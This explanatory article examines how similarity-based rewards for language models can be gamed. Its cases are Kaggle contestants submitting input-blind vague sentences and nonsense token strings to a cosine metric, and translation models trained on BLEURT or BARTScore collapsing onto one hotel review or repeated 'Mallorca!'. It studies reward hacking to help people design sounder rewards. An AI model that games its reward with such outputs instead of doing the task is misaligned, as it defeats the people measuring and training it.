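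For a reward, though, the unbalanced comparison, in which word overlap varies, is often the relevant one. If a model's samples include a near-copy of the reference with its meaning reversed and a correct answer in different words, the near-copy will usually score higher. Frias found that the best cutoff for telling agreement from reversal moved by between 0.11 and 0.56 on the cosine scale, depending on whether the overlap was high or low, but a similarity reward uses the same scale for both.

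These results need replication. The preprint has one author, and one annotator labelled the texts. Each cell has only ten pairs, so most of the individual estimates of how well an encoder tells decisions apart have confidence intervals that include chance. One model generated all the pairs, which are short software and clinical instructions. Language-model agents checked the main claims, but no independent human reviewers did. Frias openly acknowledges the risk of error, reporting that he twice believed headline results of his own that came from unmatched word overlap.

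### A deployed check that flagged nothing

Frias also audited a check in a working system meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. The check flagged a rewrite when the cosine between the old and new versions fell below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites he tested. In one, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer the drug, and the cosine was 0.9608.

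The 0 out of 56 result is weaker evidence against embeddings than it appears, because the cutoff was far too low to catch anything. The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.832, and the check also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. The encoder was also poorly suited to the task, with AUROCs of only 0.535 and 0.440 in the balanced test. But a better cutoff would not have fixed the check. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, the average of the detection rate and the correct pass rate stayed below 0.58, where 0.50 is chance. A better encoder and a correction for word overlap also failed on separately written texts.

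The results by type of error are more informative. An AUROC below 0.5 means that faulty rewrites tended to score higher than faithful ones.

| Change to the instruction | AUROC, first set | AUROC, separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

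The first set had only 5 faithful rewrites to compare with and the second had 10, so the exact values mean little, but the errors rank in a similar order in both sets.

### Strength of obligation

Weakening "must" to "should" turns a requirement into advice. In the first set, every instruction that Frias weakened this way scored higher than every faithful rewrite, probably because the edit is small. It replaces one common word with another that appears in the same contexts, while deleting a constraint removes a whole phrase. The ranking in the table may therefore reflect the size of the edit more than any special difficulty in detecting changes in obligation.

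That doesn't help someone designing a reward, because errors of obligation are small edits in practice too. A model that learns to write "you should check the patient's kidney function" where the reference has "must" would lose very little reward. Apart from this audit, there is hardly any direct evidence on obligation, and the finding needs a larger test with word overlap held constant.

### Quantities and units

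The most thorough evidence concerns errors in numbers and comes from tests of COMET, a learned metric. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had a translation model produce 100 samples for each sentence and selected the sample with the highest average COMET score against the others. This selection rule, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, maximises expected similarity, as in the derivation with the mean embedding, but only among texts that the model has produced.

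Some translations selected using COMET contained wrong numbers. One, for example, gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatched numbers by hand and found that 4.4% of numbers were actually wrong when they used BLEU to choose among the samples, and 4.6% when they used chrF++, which compares short character sequences. The figure was 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version.

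They then changed one item at a time in a good translation and recorded how much the 2020 version's score fell. These are the average changes when they scored against two human references:

| Edit | Number | Person's name | Ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character replaced, German to English | −0.041 | −0.119 | −0.410 |
| Whole item replaced, German to English | −0.111 | −0.212 | −0.496 |
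| Average over all edits, both directions | −0.068 | −0.123 | −0.360 |

The comparison in the first row is somewhat unfair, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole item avoids this problem, and a wrong noun still lowered the score more than four times as much as a wrong number.

COMET also fell short of the harder standard. When the test used the model's own samples as references, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average. The scores of two acceptable human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.11, so ordinary variation in wording could easily affect the score more than a wrong number.

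COMET did better on an earlier, easier test that Amrhein and Sennrich mention. In that test, from a 2021 competition between metrics, it mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. COMET usually ranked translations correctly when the error was the only difference between them, but gave the error too little weight when there were other differences. Retraining it on about 61,000 artificial errors reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Amrhein and Sennrich's study covers one metric and one language pair, and it predates current encoders.

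An experiment by Kersting and colleagues hints that sentence embeddings may store figures imprecisely. They used SONAR, which has a decoder that turns a vector back into text. They added a little random noise to the vector of a sentence about costs of $29 million, with a range of $7.7 to $87 million, and decoded the result ten times. All ten versions kept the $29 million, but none kept the correct range. Some gave $77 to $87 million, and others gave $7.7 to $8.7 million. The team did not show what the decoder produces without noise, so the decoder may have caused some of the errors.

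### Names and other entities

In the COMET tests, errors in names lowered the score more than errors in numbers but less than errors in ordinary nouns. Replacing a whole name with another lowered the score less than half as much as replacing a noun, even though the sentence was now about someone else.

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, found a related weakness while building a different kind of reward. Their method, FLIP, gives a small language model a response and has the model guess the instruction that produced it. The reward is the similarity between the guessed instruction and the real one, so an off-topic response should lead to a bad guess and a low reward. The team compared nine similarity measures by how often the full method picked the best of four responses on a benchmark, where chance is 25%.

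| Similarity measure | Accuracy, averaged over four small models |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 31.8% |
| Whole-text cosine, RoBERTa-large | 27.7% |

Word-level F1 counts the words that two texts share and combines precision and recall, without using embeddings. After reading examples, Wang and colleagues suggested several reasons for its success. Embeddings place "New York City" and "Los Angeles" close together, although an instruction about one is useless for the other. They also give a high score to a request with a different scope, such as an overview of the French Revolution instead of a list of three causes. Finally, instructions are short, so each shared word is more informative.

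The result for whole-text cosine is weak evidence against the encoders designers would normally choose, because RoBERTa-large is a general-purpose network, and Reimers and Gurevych had already shown that such networks compare texts poorly without further training. BERTScore was only 1.3 points behind word-level F1, and slightly ahead of it with one of the four models. The test also compared instructions, whereas a similarity reward compares answers, where paraphrase is a bigger problem for word overlap.

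### Who did what to whom

"The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" contain the same words. If each word's vector were independent of its context, the two sentences would have the same average vector and a cosine similarity of exactly 1. BERTScore would also be 1, since every word has a perfect match. Any difference in score must come from how the network adjusts each vector to the surrounding words.

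Few studies measure this error directly. Frias points to PAWS, a data set by Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) that contains sentence pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings, and notes that models failed on such pairs until they were trained on them. He and colleagues cite evidence that BERT-like networks are insensitive to word order. Neither finding measures the cosine between modern sentence embeddings, so this weakness is likely but not well established.

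### Omitted conditions

In Frias's audit, the encoder did no better than chance at telling instructions with a deleted constraint from faithful rewrites. Its results for the other types of error were further from chance.

Token matching can miss truncation. When He and colleagues cut words from the end of human-written news summaries, the combined BERTScore did not fall as they cut more. Recall fell, as it should, because parts of the reference no longer had a match. But precision rose because the remaining words were the ones that matched best, and the two changes cancelled out. The team thinks this happened because different summaries of one article tend to agree at the beginning and diverge later. Every metric passed the test on single translated sentences, where the output and the reference were nearly identical before any cuts.

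If the reference is "Take 5 mg once daily with food, unless you have kidney disease", an output that stops after "food" has nearly perfect precision but is dangerous for some patients. Omissions also turn specific answers into generic ones. If deleting each detail lowers the score only slightly, a model can reach a vague answer in small steps without ever producing an output that scores badly.

### Constraints that one reference cannot settle

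The errors so far involve information in the reference, so a better encoder could in principle give them more weight. Other requirements are harder to score by closeness to one reference. The score can reliably show whether an output meets a requirement only if every output that meets it lies closer to the reference than every output that breaks it. For each requirement below, it is easy to find an output that breaks it but lies closer to the reference than one that meets it.

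| Requirement | Close to the reference but unacceptable | Further away but acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | The 50-word reference with one word added | A correct answer in 20 different words |
| Valid JSON, a structured data format | The reference with a bracket missing | The same data in another order |
| Code that works | The reference with "<" changed to "<=" | A different algorithm with the same results |
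| Consistency across a long text | The reference with a dose on page 3 that contradicts page 1 | A consistent account in another order |
| Faithfulness to the input | The reference with one invented figure | A summary of other facts from the same source |

A few lines of code can check **format and length** from the output alone, for example by counting words or testing whether a file is valid. A similarity score detects format and length errors only indirectly, when they happen to change the embedding.

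**Code** is the clearest case of small edits with large effects. Changing one character can stop a program from running, and two programs with little text in common can do the same thing. Even an encoder that correctly classified both as sorting programs would not show whether either one works.

**Consistency across a long text** depends on how parts of the output relate to each other. Pooling merges those parts into one vector, so a single contradictory sentence in a long text contributes little to the average. Many BERT-based encoders also process no more than 512 tokens, so a contradiction after that point has no effect on the score. He et al. tested a related property by switching the order of sentences in a passage. Most metrics passed. The exceptions were some versions of MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, and of BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model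 assigns to a text.

Measuring **faithfulness to the input** requires the input, which the cosine formula leaves out. Adding a fact that isn't in the reference makes the output differ from it whether the fact is true or invented, and the score can't distinguish the two cases. He et al. found that a plain copy of the source text could score as well as a human-written output on the recall version of BERTScore. Including the source in the metric doesn't solve the problem by itself, since COMET uses the source and still underweights wrong numbers.

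Using several references helps with acceptable variation, because an output has more chances to be close to one of them. It doesn't help with the cases in the middle column of the table.

### Whether training would exploit these weaknesses

He et al. warn against reading too much into tests like theirs. Artificial errors do not cover all the mistakes real systems make, so a metric that passes every test may have other blind spots. A metric that fails a test is also not necessarily worse overall. BLEU passed all their translation tests but agrees less with human ratings than the neural metrics that failed some of them.

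The tests also cannot show what a model would learn from the score, because even a small penalty for an error can have a strong effect in training. Suppose a GRPO group contains eight near-copies of the reference, of which four are correct and score 1.00 and four have the meaning reversed and score 0.96. The standard deviation is 0.02, so the correct outputs get an advantage of 1 and the reversed ones get −1, which would push the model firmly towards the correct meaning. If differences in wording raise the standard deviation to 0.1, the same reversal lowers the advantage by only 0.4 instead of 2, and the push is much weaker relative to everything else that affects the score.

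Training favours an error only if the error comes with something that raises the score, such as wording closer to the reference, and the model produces it often enough for the algorithm to sample it. Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment partly tests this. Even without training, selecting among 100 samples with COMET produced more wrong numbers than selecting with BLEU. But selection doesn't change what the model writes, as training does. Training to maximise BLEURT has collapsed at least one translation model, so optimisation can exploit a serious flaw in a similarity score. Whether it does so in a particular task depends on the base model, the references and the length of training, none of which are included in a test on fixed pairs of texts.

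## Baseline evidence: what an output that ignores the input can score

To measure how much of a similarity score a model could get without doing the task, a developer can submit one fixed text, an input-blind output, for every case and average the scores. The derivation with the mean embedding implies that this average will be high when the references resemble each other, but it doesn't show how the average compares with the score of a serious attempt at the task.

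A 2024 contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, provides that comparison. More than 2,000 teams competed for the highest average similarity to a set of hidden references, so they had a strong incentive to find out what the score rewarded. Several of the leading teams relied on text unrelated to the individual cases.

### The task and the score

In the "LLM Prompt Recovery" contest, the organisers had Gemma, a Google language model, rewrite about 1,300 texts, each according to an instruction such as "Convert this into a sea shanty". Entrants wrote programs to guess the instruction from the original and rewritten texts.

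*Business Understanding*, part of one competitor's published notes, describes the scoring rule. The encoder sentence-t5-base embedded each guess and the true instruction, and the guess's score was the cube of the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Kaggle cubed the similarity "to attenuate the generous score given by embedding vectors for incorrect answers".

As payanotty (2024) points out in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, a set of Japanese slides, Kaggle gave entrants only one example of an original text, its instruction and the result. Teams had to make their own training data, usually with other language models, and couldn't tell how closely it resembled the hidden instructions. They received a public score for each entry during the contest, but Kaggle kept back the private scores that decided the final ranking.

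Most of the evidence comes from competitors' notes and blog posts, which were not peer-reviewed. But the scores came from Kaggle's server, and the accounts largely agree.

### One vague sentence for every case

*Business Understanding*, from one competitor's notes, reports a score of 0.60 early in the contest for submitting "Improve the text to this." as the guess for every case. *Iteration 9. Mean prompt optimization* (2024), from the same competitor's notes, gives a public score of 0.63 for a sentence that someone published in early April 2024. That sentence began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and ended with a request for "maintaining the original meaning but altering the tone". It isn't quite grammatical, and it would fit almost any rewriting task.

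That competitor also spent weeks building systems that did use the texts. *Iteration 6. Few shot prompt engineering* (2024) lists 17 scored runs in which a large language model's prompt included worked examples of the task. Ten scored below 0.60, three scored above it, and none reached 0.63. *Solution Summary* gives the results for models that the competitor fine-tuned for the task.

| Submission | Depends on the input? | Public score |
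|---|---|---|
| The original text, copied | Yes | 0.38 |
| "Improve the text to this." | No | 0.60 |
| The longer vague sentence | No | 0.63 |
| Guesses from prompted models | Yes | 0.51–0.62 |
| Best model fine-tuned on public data | Yes | 0.60 |
| Best model fine-tuned on the competitor's own data | Yes | 0.62 |
| Four fine-tuned models, guesses joined together | Yes | 0.64 |
| The same, with the longer vague sentence added | Partly | 0.66 |

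The competitor put the uncertainty of a public score at about 0.02, so 0.63 and 0.62 are best treated as a tie. A fine-tuned model with billions of parameters therefore gained nothing on this score from reading the two texts. Model size also made little difference, since replacing Mistral 7B with the much larger Mixtral in the same program left the score at 0.62.

Copying the original text scored far worse than either fixed sentence, even though a copy depends on the input. To score well without using the input, an output therefore has to be the same kind of text as the references, which here meant sounding like an instruction to rewrite something.

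The 0.63 probably overstates slightly how well the longer sentence scores in general, because competitors tried many sentences against the public score and this was the best of them. *Solution Summary* partly credits "the power of optimization of Kaggle", where some 2,000 people could each make five submissions a day. None of these accounts gives the private score of the sentence on its own.

clist.by's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024), a third-party list that covers only a few entrants, shows a score of 0.63 for 468th place and 0.61 for 1,332nd. On those figures, if the sentence's private score was also 0.63, submitting it 1,300 times would have beaten at least 840 of the 2,175 teams.

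Systems that read the texts could score higher. Roschild.Rui (2024), in *[LLM Prompt Recovery](PV:0.67)银牌方案总结(1)*, a Chinese blog post on a medal-winning entry, reports public scores of 0.64, 0.65 and 0.65 for the team's three separate models. clist.by lists 0.71 for both second and third place. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* describes an entry that scored 0.657, which was 0.059 below the winner, so the winning score was about 0.716. The 0.657 entry placed in the top 3.4% of teams, though it scored less than 0.03 above the fixed sentence's public score.

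### Why specific guesses earned so little

One reason is that very different instructions can produce the same rewritten text, as *Solution Summary* points out. If the result replaces "beautiful" with "cute", the instruction may have named those two words or just asked for different wording. The text doesn't show which, so some uncertainty about the reference instruction remains however well a model reads it. A vague guess may reflect that uncertainty better than a specific one. But the fixed sentence was the same for every case, including the clear ones, so it was not a response to ambiguity.

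The competitors' lack of data added to the uncertainty. *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* reports a score of 0.81 on the competitor's own test set, where GPT-4 had written the reference instructions and the model had trained on similar ones. The same approach scored around 0.60 on the hidden cases. Specific guesses could score well, then, when the model had trained on the same kind of instruction. The fixed sentence "Improve the text to this." also did worse on familiar examples, always scoring below 0.60 on those the competitor tried at home and once only 0.38.

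The score also gave little credit for close guesses. Yüksel, a contestant, published the scores of seven guesses at the instruction "Convert this text into a sea shanty". Here they are, with the cosine before cubing calculated from each score.

| Guess | Score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| Convert this text into a shanty. | 0.901 | 0.966 |
| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 | 0.861 |
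| Make this text better. | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Convert this text into song lyrics. | 0.609 | 0.848 |
| Improve this text. | 0.604 | 0.846 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.593 | 0.840 |

A program that understood enough to recognise the output as a song scored only 0.017 more than one that wrote "Make this text better". If it wrote "song lyrics" instead, it scored less. But the word "shanty" added 0.26 to the score for "song". In a training run, a reward like this would barely distinguish a vague answer from a roughly right one, and a model would have to produce almost exactly the right answer before the reward rose sharply.

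The break-even of about 7% in the theory section came from this list, with the rap instruction as the wrong guess and "Make this text better" as the vague one. It is this low because every wrong guess in Yüksel's list is a near miss that also asks for a musical version of the text. If a typical wrong guess scored a more realistic 0.45, the break-even would be 31%, which fits the contest, where specific guesses often lost to a vague sentence. If every wrong guess scored as well as "Convert this text into a song", a specific guess would be the better choice at any level of confidence. The vague sentence's score also varies from one reference to another, so 7%, which comes from a single reference and a handful of guesses, only illustrates how to use the formula.

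Cubing favours specific guesses in principle, but it did not prevent any of this. *Iteration 6. Few shot prompt engineering* concludes that if the fixed sentence scored 0.60 and a simple use of Mixtral scored 0.52, the sentence must have been closer to the hidden instructions on average. More erratic guesses would have gained from cubing.

The competitor also had GPT-4 reword instructions without changing their meaning. The reworded versions always scored above 0.70, so a correct answer with different wording might score only 0.07 more than the fixed sentence's average.

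### Adding a vague sentence to a real guess

Competitors could submit a vague answer and a specific one in the same text. *Solution Summary* reports that joining the guesses of four models and adding the vague sentence at the end raised the public score from 0.64 to 0.66 and the private score from 0.65 to 0.67. The added sentence was the same in every case, so it contained no information about any of them. Adding "Improve the text to this." to Mixtral's guesses had earlier raised their public score from 0.61 to 0.63.

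These gains are about as large as the stated uncertainty of a public score, but they are more reliable than that suggests. Both versions of each submission were scored on the same hidden cases, which removes much of the noise. The gains also appeared in both the public and private scores.

Joining several specific guesses also helped. Four guesses from one model scored 0.64 where a single guess scored 0.62. payanotty offers an explanation, which the slides label as speculation. The encoder averages token vectors, so the embedding of two joined texts should lie roughly halfway between their separate embeddings. Suppose two guesses have cosines s₁ and s₂ with the reference and a cosine of t with each other. If joining them worked exactly like averaging their embeddings, the result would have a cosine with the reference of

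(s₁ + s₂) / √(2 + 2t)

If all three cosines are 0.85, this gives 0.884. The cubed score rises from 0.61 to 0.69 because the errors of the two guesses partly cancel, even though neither guess has improved. The actual gains were much smaller, probably for two reasons. The encoder reads the joined text as a whole, so each guess changes the token vectors of the other, and a longer guess counts for more in the average.

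This is a practical example of the hedge described in the theory section. Kaggle asked which instruction had produced a text, and a list of four different instructions with a remark about tone is useless as an answer.

Other teams built the vague sentence into their guesses. Roschild.Rui's team forced one of its models to start every answer with "Please improve this text using the writing style" and then appended the end of the vague sentence, so the model wrote only the middle, for example "of a sea pirate". If the model wrote fewer than 15 characters, the program submitted the whole vague sentence instead. The team's prompt, taken from a public program, also prohibited mentioning any person, place or thing from the original text. payanotty tried a similar rule against names, places and numbers but dropped it from the final entry.

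A second model in the same entry predicted the instruction's embedding from the two texts, then submitted the closest match from a pool of about 1.4 million existing instructions. The pool included 150 general-purpose instructions written by GPT-4, each with a public score of at least 0.58. When several embeddings are possible, a network tends to predict their mean, so this model's predictions should often have been close to a general instruction. The post doesn't report how often that happened.

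Roschild.Rui reports that deleting the full stops between joined guesses raised the public score by about 0.01, half the gain from adding the vague sentence to the four-model ensemble.

*Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* lists appending generic prompts among its methods "to game the metric". This was deliberate reward hacking by people, so it shows which texts score well more clearly than it shows what a model would learn by itself.

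### Meaningless strings that scored higher still

Yüksel's token search produced an input-blind nonsense string, "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", that scored higher than every natural sentence in the comparison. At each of ten positions in turn, the search tried every token in the encoder's vocabulary and kept the one that raised the average similarity the most. It went through the text twice. More elaborate searches raised the score only slightly further. Yüksel combined these findings with a fine-tuned model and finished 11th.

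The winning team used a similar string. payanotty quotes the team's advice for raising any prediction's score by up to 0.05, which was to append a text containing "Think A Human Plucrarea" followed by several repeats of "lucrarea". The Romanian word "lucrarea" also appears in the string that Yüksel found, so the two searches probably exploited the same feature of the encoder.

The slides attribute the winner's string to a technical accident. In one software version of sentence-t5-base, adding several copies of the end-of-text marker raises the cosine similarity. Kaggle used another version that did not treat the marker as special, so the team searched exhaustively for ordinary text whose embedding was close to the marker's. This exploit depends on details of one encoder and its software, whereas a vague sentence works because it resembles the references. Another encoder would probably need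 a different string, and might not have one that works as well.

One team submitted the same string, which it had found by search, for every case. *Prompt Recovery Challenge*, the team's own account, reports that this entry came 12th on the public ranking and 13th on the private one, out of 2,175 teams. The account doesn't give the score, but Roschild.Rui mentions that a private score of 0.657 placed 81st, and third place had 0.71, so the string must have scored between the two. An output with no connection to the input did better than about 99% of the entries, most of which presumably used the input.

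The team first had to reconstruct what the hidden instructions were like. It generated about 10,000 random word sequences a minute and kept the roughly 0.5% whose similarity to certain test sentences matched the scores Kaggle had given those sentences. A program then mutated candidate strings over many generations and kept the ones closest on average to the surviving sequences. These strings usually had 50 to 60 words before the team pruned them. The string's private score was only about half a percentage point below its public one, so the team had not simply fitted it to the public cases.

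The same team also tested whether using the input would improve its score. It sorted its reconstructed instructions into 13 topics and searched for a separate string for each. These strings scored 1% to 8% better than the general string on their own topic and 1% to 8% worse on the others. To choose a string, the program had to infer the topic from the original and rewritten texts. It was right about 40% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing, but the team calculated that a meaningful gain would require 60%.

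This is a real example of the break-even problem. If a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, using the input raises the expected score only when the choice is right more than 50% of the time. The program was nearly six times better than chance at identifying the topic, but it still scored highest when its output ignored that prediction.

payanotty describes another high-ranking entry, in 12th place, that worked on similar lines but with readable words. That team built a test set from the scores of between 40 and 90 generic prompts, started from the word "Rewrite", and kept adding words that raised the score.

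### Whether newer encoders share the weakness

The contest used only one encoder, sentence-t5-base, which was not a strong one. *Business Understanding* mentions complaints in the contest's forum that it was a poor choice. Yüksel expects encoders with more parameters and training data to resist nonsense strings better, because they might learn to place gibberish far from the centre of the embedding space. But he suspects that this would only make such strings harder to find, and that vague text could still sit near the centre.

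Nobody seems to have published a test of this. It would be simple to run, since it needs only a set of instructions, a few fixed sentences, a token search and some recent encoders. Until someone runs it, we shouldn't assume the 0.63 carries over to another encoder.

The closest evidence is Ren, Sun and Liang's comparison of mean embeddings. The highest average cosine a fixed output could reach varied widely between encoders, up to 0.85. The fixed sentence in the Kaggle contest had an average cosine of at most 0.857, the cube root of its score of 0.63. Some recent encoders therefore probably score a fixed output about as high as sentence-t5-base did, and others score it lower, though references as similar to each other as the contest's would raise the score for all of them.

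### Fixed outputs in brain decoding

Outputs that ignore the input can also do well on BERTScore, the token-matching score. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied decoders that use brain recordings to reconstruct the speech a person is hearing. They examined how much of the decoders' reported success depends on the recordings. As one check, they scored a few fixed phrases as if a decoder had produced them.

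| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 0.953 |
| "the" | 0.826 | 0.965 |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 0.997 |

The word error rate is the number of word changes needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. A rate above 0.95 means the output contains almost none of what the person heard. Yet "the the" had a higher BERTScore than the score of about 0.84 that an earlier study reported for decoding from real brain recordings.

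The team's explanation is that short, common fragments fit many contexts, so they partly match almost any reference. Every "the" in the output is likely to have a close match in an English reference, which gives high BERTScore precision. Recall should be lower because the other words in the reference have no real counterpart in the output. But raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range, so even a poor match adds a lot to the average.

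That narrow range also limits what can be concluded from the 0.80 for "I don't know". The paper doesn't mention rescaling the scores, and on the raw scale two unrelated sentences may score nearly as much. The comparison with 0.84 is more informative but not exact, because the earlier result came from a separate study that may have used different sentences. Only one of the four phrases scored above 0.84. The safest conclusion is that a BERTScore of 0.84 doesn't by itself show that a decoder has recovered anything from the brain.

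The same team ran a second blind test, which replaced the recordings with random noise. The system had to pick out the next token of the speech. It ranked the right one first 90.6% of the time with real recordings and 66.3% with noise, compared with 0.8% for random choice. This result did not depend on similarity. The noise was as long as the original recording, which helped the system identify the sentence. When the team cut everything to a fixed length, the figures fell to 5.1% for real recordings and 1.5% for noise.

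On some tasks, an output that ignores the input scores almost nothing. When the system had to pick which of 1,464 audio clips matched a recording, it was right 44% of the time with real recordings and 0.08% of the time with noise, which is about chance. This kind of task allows no vague answer, because every candidate is a specific clip and only one is correct.

### Reading a score against its blind baseline

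A blind baseline makes other scores easier to interpret. If b is the baseline and s is a system's score, the share of the remaining distance that the system has covered is

(s − b) / (1 − b)

With b = 0.63, the winning Kaggle entry's score of 0.716 becomes 0.23. The joined guesses of four fine-tuned models drop from 0.64 to 0.03, and the single fine-tuned model, at 0.62, falls slightly below zero. BERTScore's optional rescaling works the same way, but its baseline is the average score of random sentence pairs. The best fixed output is a stricter baseline because someone has chosen it to score well.

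These shares are rough because the public and private scores came from different cases, and because a perfect 1 requires the exact wording of the reference. A correct paraphrase scoring 0.75 would get a share of only 0.32, so the formula understates how well a system understood the task. The baseline also depends on how thoroughly people have searched for a good fixed output. In this contest it rose from 0.60 to 0.63 with a better sentence and to at least 0.657 with a string found by search. Trying three or four vague sentences therefore gives only a lower bound on the best score a fixed output can get.

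Subtracting the baseline makes the score easier to interpret, but it doesn't change what GRPO reinforces, because subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the advantages unchanged.

A model trained on such a score won't necessarily learn to write the fixed sentence. None of the competitors' accounts describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on the contest score. People and search programs looked for high-scoring texts, and they could try any string. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already sometimes produces. A model that writes ordinary English will almost never produce "PieceICWLISHTION", but it could easily produce "Please improve this text". The vague sentence is therefore the more likely result, even though it scores lower.

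Whether the reward favors vague outputs depends on how well the model's genuine attempts score. On the hidden Kaggle cases, they scored about the same as the fixed sentence or lower, so a model could have gained by switching to it. On the competitor's own test set, they scored 0.81, so switching to a sentence that scored below 0.60 on familiar examples would have lowered the score a lot. A developer can make this comparison before training by scoring one fixed sentence and a sample of the untrained model's answers against the same references.

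## Training runs in which the score and the task came apart

A fixed text with a high score can harm training only if the model learns to produce it. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to maximise several automatic scores, one at a time. The models trained on two of the scores, BLEURT and BARTScore, learned to do this, often writing the same sentence whatever the source text was.

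BLEURT is a learned metric, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, so neither is a cosine between embeddings. The same experiment tested BERTScore, which does use cosines, and the model trained with it did not collapse.

### How the translators were trained

Earlier studies had trained translation models to maximise BLEU, and Yan and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if newer metrics based on neural networks were used instead. They started with ordinary models trained on between 1.3 and 4.3 million sentence pairs to translate between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned these models with minimum risk training.

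In minimum risk training, the model proposes candidate translations y of a source sentence x, and a loss Δ measures how far each one falls short of the reference r. The risk is the expected loss:

risk(x) = Σ P(y | x) · Δ(y, r)

The loss falls as the metric rises, so minimising the risk means maximising the expected score. No one can score every possible translation, so Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates from beam search, which looks for the model's most probable outputs. Implementations usually rescale the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. Each update then makes a candidate more likely if its score is above the group's probability-weighted average, and less likely if below. GRPO works similarly but samples its candidates at random, which gives more variety than beam search.

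For each metric, the team kept the saved version of the model that scored highest on it and checked how the other scores had changed. These are the changes for English to German, as percentages of the starting score. A fall of more than 100% means a positive score became negative.

| Score used as the reward | Change in that score | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET | Steps to the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
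| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | 100 |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% | 550 |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% | 5,750 |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% | 1,950 |

### One hotel review for a third of the test set

With BLEURT as the reward, the English–German model mostly stopped translating. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced one garbled German hotel review 689 times and a version that differs only in one capital letter another 386 times. Together they made up more than a third of its output. The review praises the hotel's location and staff and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

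Yan and colleagues also measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which is highest when every sentence is different. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. The BLEURT-trained model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about the same as if the model had used 96 sentences equally often.

The review scored well against references that had nothing to do with it:

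| Reference | BLEURT score of the hotel review |
|---|---|
| "a" | 0.897 |
| "123" | 0.869 |
| "May the sunshine always be with you." | 0.834 |

BLEURT rose by 15% during training, so the model scored higher after it collapsed than when it was translating properly. If its final average was in the same range as these three scores, the proper translations had averaged roughly 0.73 to 0.78. This is worse than the hedging problem in the theory section, where a generic output scores best only if the model is unsure enough of the right answer. When a fixed output scores higher than a typical good translation, switching to it raises the score even if the model can translate the sentence.

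The hotel review also makes definite claims rather than vague ones, and nobody would choose it as a compromise between 3,003 unrelated sentences. Like the nonsense strings from the Kaggle contest, it does not depend on the input, and it exploits a fault in one network. The derivation with the mean embedding does not cover such faults.

### Where the hotel review came from

Yan and colleagues traced the review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many hotel reviews with nearly the same content, such as "The room was clean and comfortable." A translation model trained on so many of them can easily produce another, even when the source sentence is unrelated. BLEURT scored such sentences highly, so training made them more common. The team suggests that these high scores have a related cause, since BLEURT's own training data come from translation corpora and include many artificial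 examples.

This explains how the model could come to write a hotel review, but frequent sentences cannot be the whole cause. The German–English model learned from the same corpus, with the same reviews, and it did not collapse. The other language pairs show a similar split. These are the changes when BLEURT was the reward:

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
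| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% |
| German to English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% |

BLEURT was a reasonable reward when the output was English, and COMET scores rose with it. This is most likely because BLEURT is more reliable for English text than for German or Chinese, although the study did not test this directly. The study also did not remove the hotel reviews and retrain, which would have shown whether the model then collapsed onto some other sentence.

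A developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop the Finnish run, because BLEURT rose by 2.2%, which looks like a modest improvement. Meanwhile, BLEU fell by half. BLEU can fall because a model has found different but acceptable wording, but COMET and BERTScore fell too.

### "Mallorca!" and other easy text

BARTScore failed more widely. When it was the reward, BLEU fell by at least 98% in five of the six translation directions, all but Finnish to English. The German–English model's two most common outputs, which appeared 141 and 137 times, were the word "Mallorca!" repeated many times.

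Yan and colleagues think that the method of scoring is at fault. BARTScore rates a text highly if a language model finds it easy to generate, and repetition is very easy to predict once it has started. Suppose the first "Mallorca!" has a probability of one in 100,000 and each of the next 19 has a probability of 0.99. The average log-probability is then about −0.59. A good translation in which every token has a probability of 0.3 averages −1.20, so the repetition scores better. (The probabilities are made up for illustration.)

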